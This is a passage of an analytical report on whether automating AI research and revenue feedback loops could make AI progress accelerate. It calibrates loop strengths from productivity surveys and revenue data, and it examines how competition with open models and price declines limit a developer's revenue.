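This only works if the same improvements help both researchers and customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which have economic value. If algorithmic progress raised only narrow capabilities, it would bring in no revenue, and growth would accelerate only if one loop had a strength above 1 by itself. At strengths of 0.56 and 0.48, the two loops together produce acceleration only if at least 85 per cent of each algorithmic gain, measured as growth in effective compute,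 also reaches the capabilities that customers pay for (this report's arithmetic).

### The general theorem

The condition comes from a theorem by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* It covers any number of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. To apply it, one lists how much each flow of new improvements or purchases responds to a 1 per cent rise in each stock. In the example with both loops at full strength, the list is:

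| | Algorithms 1% better | Training compute 1% larger |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of algorithmic improvements | +0.56% | +0.56% |
| Purchases of training compute | +0.48% | +0.48% |

Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is above one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a set of changes when it keeps their proportions the same. If algorithms improve by 0.56 per cent and training compute grows by 0.48 per cent, effective compute rises by 1.04 per cent. Discoveries then rise by 0.58 per cent and purchases by 0.50 per cent. These are 1.04 times the original changes, so the eigenvalue is 1.04.

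Forethought's earlier essay *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* drew on unpublished mathematics by two of the theorem's four authors. It gave each loop's chance of sustaining acceleration alone as about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, and a higher chance of acceleration with all three loops together.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. That level of automation is an assumption of the simulation, so the result doesn't show how strong the loops are today.

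### From revenue to compute

Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute and data accumulate one for one with output, so 1 per cent more revenue buys 1 per cent more new compute. They argue that a single firm can buy more chips without much effect on prices. If a very large buyer pushed prices up as much as in the earlier example, an ε of 0.48 would count as only 0.37, and the total would fall from 1.04 to 0.93.

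The distinction between a firm and an economy matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, who on average expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year and its slope on compute is 6.5, that forecast implies an ε of about 0.001 for the whole economy. An AI developer can have a far higher ε because it can draw spending away from other companies, but it has less room to do so as it grows.

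Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops uncalibrated for simplicity and because they expect the larger loops to be slower. Calibrating them would also require five more elasticities (η, τ, d, e and i), and they have a usable estimate only for τ.

A slower loop can still take the total above one. Its delay affects how soon growth accelerates. This delay may be long, because a firm can adopt a better algorithm much faster than it can build a data centre.

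### Fifteen per cent against nine

For the research loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, meaning how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. They set it at one because algorithms and research effort have both improved roughly threefold each year. The second is the response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence. The third is the slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does.

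The product exceeds one if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this measure, Anthropic would cross the threshold if adopting the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

They then compare the threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside the coding tool Claude Code. Studies then had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain in an internal survey for Claude Mythos Preview's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent a point, too little for the research loop to accelerate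 on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic has not made clear what the figure means and has published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. The calculation also combines two models, because staff rated Mythos Preview while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. Each point of difference between the two models' scores would change the result by about half a percentage point.

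Other workers report smaller gains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). It asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. AI can build a data dashboard much faster than a person can, but a dashboard that isn't very useful adds little value. According to Cunningham and colleagues, respondents said they created 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

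### Adding revenue to the estimate

The rounded 9 per cent gives the research loop a strength of 0.59 (0.09 × 6.5). Adding the ε of 0.48 from threefold yearly revenue growth brings the total to 1.07, just above one. With the unrounded continuous rate, the research loop's strength is 0.56 and the total is 1.04. If the speed-up was only twofold, the loop's strength is 0.28 and the total is 0.76. With a 1.4-fold speed-up, the total is 0.62. These calculations and the rest in this section are this report's own.

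An extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort and revenue by a combined 15 per cent or so. A fourfold speed-up contributes 8.7 percentage points and threefold revenue growth contributes 7.3, for a total of 16. The slope multiplies both contributions, so even a small error in it matters. With the other inputs unchanged, the slope times this total falls below one if the slope is less than about 6.3.

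The sum so far omits a third term, revenue's effect on research compute. If the return to research is one and the firm divides its research budget efficiently, this term equals ε multiplied by compute's share of that budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the other two thirds, the term would add 0.32 at an ε of 0.48.

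The table also includes results for three other sets of inputs. In one, the speed-up applies only to the one-third of research effort that comes from people. The other two use the rate of algorithmic progress that, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, matches the index's rise of 14 points a year.

| Inputs | Research loop | Revenue loop (ε) | Sum | Sum with research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
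| Fourfold speed-up | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Twofold speed-up | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| Fourfold, but only for people's share | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Fourfold, slope 6.5, algorithms 1.9-fold a year | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fourfold, slope 4.0, algorithms 7.4-fold a year | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

Every row except the first is below one without research compute, and most are one or more with it. The choice of which routes to include therefore matters as much as the disputed survey. However, the last column may be too high. If Anthropic's staff became more productive partly because they had more compute for running Claude, the first and third terms count some of the same gain.

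The value of ε is also uncertain. The range that best fits the revenue data is 0.3 to 0.8, which gives a simple sum of 0.86 to 1.36 with a fourfold speed-up and 0.58 to 1.08 with a twofold one.

The ECI's steady rise is evidence against the higher totals. If the total replaces ε in the steady-growth formula, with the same outside progress as before, even a total of 0.76 would eventually raise the index by 38 points a year, nearly three times the observed rate. Either the total is lower, or AI's contribution to research is too recent to have had its full effect. The second explanation is plausible because most of the reported speed-up came within about a year.

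Cunningham and colleagues propose also estimating the research loop from what companies spend on running AI researchers. Existing estimates suggest that one more ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same model. Inference would then have to take 50 to 100 per cent of research spending for the research loop to reach one on its own. If ε is 0.48, a share of 27 to 53 per cent would be enough.

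No company has published its share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent, but it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of that compute.

### Growth spurts

The research loop is probably getting stronger. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect recent models to have contributed more per point than earlier ones. If the speed-up went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points added 17 per cent, which is above the threshold even without revenue.

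It could also fall again. Suppose a training method has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement in that stage cuts the total from 100 to 55, but another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. After the first improvement, the second stage's share of the compute is 9 per cent rather than 50, so further gains there matter correspondingly less. A research loop of 0.56 would by then have fallen to about 0.10, and its sum with an ε of 0.48 would have fallen from 1.04 to 0.58.

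Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept bringing gains.

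Returns may also shrink as the number of AI researchers grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that researchers can speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful tasks and combine the results. In standard models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, which the article considers implausible for the huge numbers that automation would allow.

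A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the research loop but strengthen the revenue loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether research labour can replace experimental compute or needs more of it to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's evidence inconclusive. In the extreme case where only experimental compute limits progress, smarter AI researchers add nothing and the research loop falls to zero. Revenue would still buy both training compute and experiments, and with a return to research of one, the total would be 2ε, or 0.96 at an ε of 0.48.

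Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a short spurt could have lasting effects on a firm that sells its models. Growth would slow again once the research loop weakened, but the firm would keep the better algorithms and any data centres it had bought with the extra revenue.

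## When revenue depends on a firm's lead over its rivals

The calculations so far assume that a firm's revenue depends on how capable its own models are. But a customer who can get nearly the same work from a much cheaper model has little reason to pay extra for a slightly better one. A reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast pointed out that if enough companies stayed close to the frontier, competition could squeeze revenue even while capability rose without limit. Whether the loop could continue under such competition depends on how long a firm's lead lasts and how much customers will pay for it.

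### How a small budget catches up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that money may not buy a lasting lead. They compare a developer that raises its training budget 3.57-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget, train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, which multiply effective compute by 3.92 a year. Each model's loss is

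L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor for both developers.

The gap between the two losses widens at first, then narrows because the large developer has little left to gain. With these figures, the gap is 0.12 after one year, peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 after ten (this report's arithmetic). By then the large developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the small one. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan's group found, the gap peaks only after about ten years.

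Gundlach and colleagues get a similar rise and fall in the large developer's advantage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The advantage lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. They are less sure that the gap closes when models learn from data they generate themselves, or when models compete directly and a small difference decides which one wins.

### The same models on another scale

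A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three researchers who wrote the earlier paper, showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the result depends on how performance is measured. They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure with no upper limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. With natural logarithms, that function rises by only 0.69 as compute goes from 10^25 to 10^50 operations. A score that rises with the logarithm of compute grows much faster, so the large developer's lead on it keeps widening.

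They illustrate this with METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. They assume that the large developer's horizon doubles every seven months and that the small developer follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. The figures below come from this report's calculation with their published constants:

| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, large | Success on one-hour tasks, small | Time horizon, large | Time horizon, small |
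|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 42% | 3.5 hours | 0.7 hours |
| 7 | 99% | 87% | 404 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99% | 154,000 hours | 248 hours |

Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylized estimates rather than forecasts, and the horizon of 154,000 hours is only illustrative. A customer who needs reliable help with one-hour tasks could eventually buy from the small developer and notice no difference, but one who wants to delegate the longest possible project would always prefer the large developer.

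A common argument for diminishing returns is also weaker when performance is measured by error rate. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that each extra dollar of compute buys a smaller advantage than before. It cites a rise in MMLU scores from roughly 70 to 86.4 per cent with GPT-4, at well over ten times the training cost. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the error rate fell by more than half, from roughly 30 to 13.6 per cent. Someone who pays to avoid errors might consider that a large improvement.

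A large developer may keep its revenue advantage even as the gap closes. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best, so even a tiny lead wins the whole contract. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make the same point about trading and law, where customers want to beat an opponent. They add that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage if it has built its models into products that are hard to leave.

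### A rival at a fixed delay

Real competitors keep up better than the one in these papers, which moves at 55 per cent of the leader's speed and so falls another 0.45 years behind every year. According to Fogelson and colleagues, providers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have matched expensive models, often in less than a year.

As an illustration with invented customers, suppose that a rival always follows four months behind the leader. If the leader's index rises by 14 points a year, its lead is always 4.7 points. Suppose also that revenue per customer rises tenfold for every 15 points of lead, borrowing the rate that the AI Futures Project fitted to capability itself. Compared with a firm that has no lead, the leader then earns this many times as much per customer:

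| Index points gained a year | Two-month delay | Four-month delay | Eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 28 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 17.6 |

These figures stay the same from year to year. After three years at 14 points a year, the leader's model scores 42 points more, but each customer still pays what they paid at the start. If progress then slows to 7 points a year, revenue per customer falls by 30 per cent, even though the models are still improving.

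Loop strength in this example depends on when it is measured. With the slope of 6.5 used earlier, 10 per cent more compute adds 0.6 points to the lead and raises revenue per customer by 10 per cent, so ε is about one. Four months later the rival has made the same gain and the extra revenue is gone, so ε is zero. To keep its lead, the leader must keep multiplying its compute, and it can pay for this only through more customers or more use per customer.

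The leader can't safely stop either, as Patel objected to Amodei, because the rival would catch up within four months and revenue per customer would halve. Firms could therefore keep raising their training budgets to protect what they already earn, even if this spending added nothing to the industry's total revenue. Investors would have to cover the rising cost, with less and less reason to do so.

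### Prices and open models in 2026

The delay and the price pressure are both real. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. It also cites a finding by the investment research company Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell 97 per cent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. This is roughly a sevenfold fall each year, somewhat slower than the tenfold fall Altman described.

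Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter from models less than six months old. We would expect this if customers pay mainly for a lead, because a model doesn't get worse in the six months after its release. But many customers may switch to each new version because it costs about the same as the old one, so the figure doesn't prove that older models lose their value.

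OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a clearer example of a model whose advantage did not last. It was OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, and it cost developers $75 per million input tokens. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 at $2 per million and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, because the cheaper model performed as well or better on many important tasks. Developers could buy access to GPT-4.5 for less than five months, and the model that replaced it was OpenAI's own, not a rival's. GPT-4.5 probably didn't earn back its training cost, but OpenAI has not published the model's cost or revenue. What the company learned from it may also have improved later models.

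Customers still pay for the best models in some settings. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to many companies' models, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. By this report's arithmetic, its customers must have paid at least nearly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else did on average. Developers seem to use cheap models for most of their text and pay more where quality matters. They can switch models more easily than most businesses can, so other customers may respond less to price.

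Changes in relative quality may also help explain why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 while OpenAI's sped up. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's weaker relative quality in a period when users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The two companies' combined revenue grew by about 75 per cent in the second quarter and a little under 50 per cent in the third, so their combined growth slowed much less than Anthropic's did. This fits a market in which customers move to whichever firm is ahead, though Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

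### Lower prices and greater use

The usual response to concerns about falling prices is that customers will use more AI. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told TechCentral.ie that even a 90 per cent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

Anthropic's customers have increased their spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent in September 2026. For every $100 that a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who left or cut back. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900.

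These figures contradict the prediction of constant revenue per customer. If revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points of lead, a ninefold increase would require the lead to widen by 14 points in a year, as if Anthropic's rivals had made no progress. Even if customers pay more for a lead than the illustration assumes, such an increase is hard to attribute to the lead alone when open models are only four months behind.

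More plausibly, customers found much more work for the models to do. Some of that increase probably came from better models and some from customers who had only been experimenting a year earlier. The retention rate can't separate these two causes or show how much of the gain came at the expense of OpenAI or others.

Revenue therefore seems to depend on both a firm's lead, which affects how much more it can charge than its rivals, and the absolute capability of its models, which affects how much work customers can give them. If a tenfold rise in compute triples the amount of paid work and the price per unit of work holds steady, ε is 0.48 even if the lead never changes. If the price per unit also halves, revenue rises only 1.5-fold and ε is 0.18. Greater use can keep the loop going only while it grows faster than prices fall.

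### Revenue with a ceiling

Paid work could also run out. Fogelson and colleagues note that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending, as it has so far. If revenue has an upper limit or grows too slowly, the compute gap between large and small developers may shrink, reducing the large developers' lead. Training budgets would then level off, as Amodei expects.

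The approach to such a limit would be gradual. Suppose that customers will never pay more than $100 billion a year for a certain kind of AI work, perhaps because that is what they now pay people to do it. While the market is nearly empty, revenue grows as the 0.8 power of compute, and it levels off along an S-shaped curve as the market fills. If R is revenue and M is the limit, ε is then 0.8 × (1 − R/M):

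| Annual revenue | ε | Compute, multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 0.64 | – |
| $50bn | 0.40 | 5.7 |
| $80bn | 0.16 | 5.7 |
| $95bn | 0.04 | 7.0 |

A firm that measured an ε of 0.64 at $20 billion in revenue and assumed it would stay constant would expect 32 times as much compute to bring in $184 billion. It would actually earn $80 billion. If it had ordered its data centres based on the $184 billion forecast, it would be unable to pay for them.

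An estimate made near the ceiling can be just as misleading, by being too low. If the next model could do a wider range of work, worth up to $1 trillion a year, and customers valued it along a curve of the same shape, ε at $80 billion would rise from 0.16 to 0.74. An estimate of loop strength therefore holds only near the level of compute, the kinds of work and the competition for which it was made.
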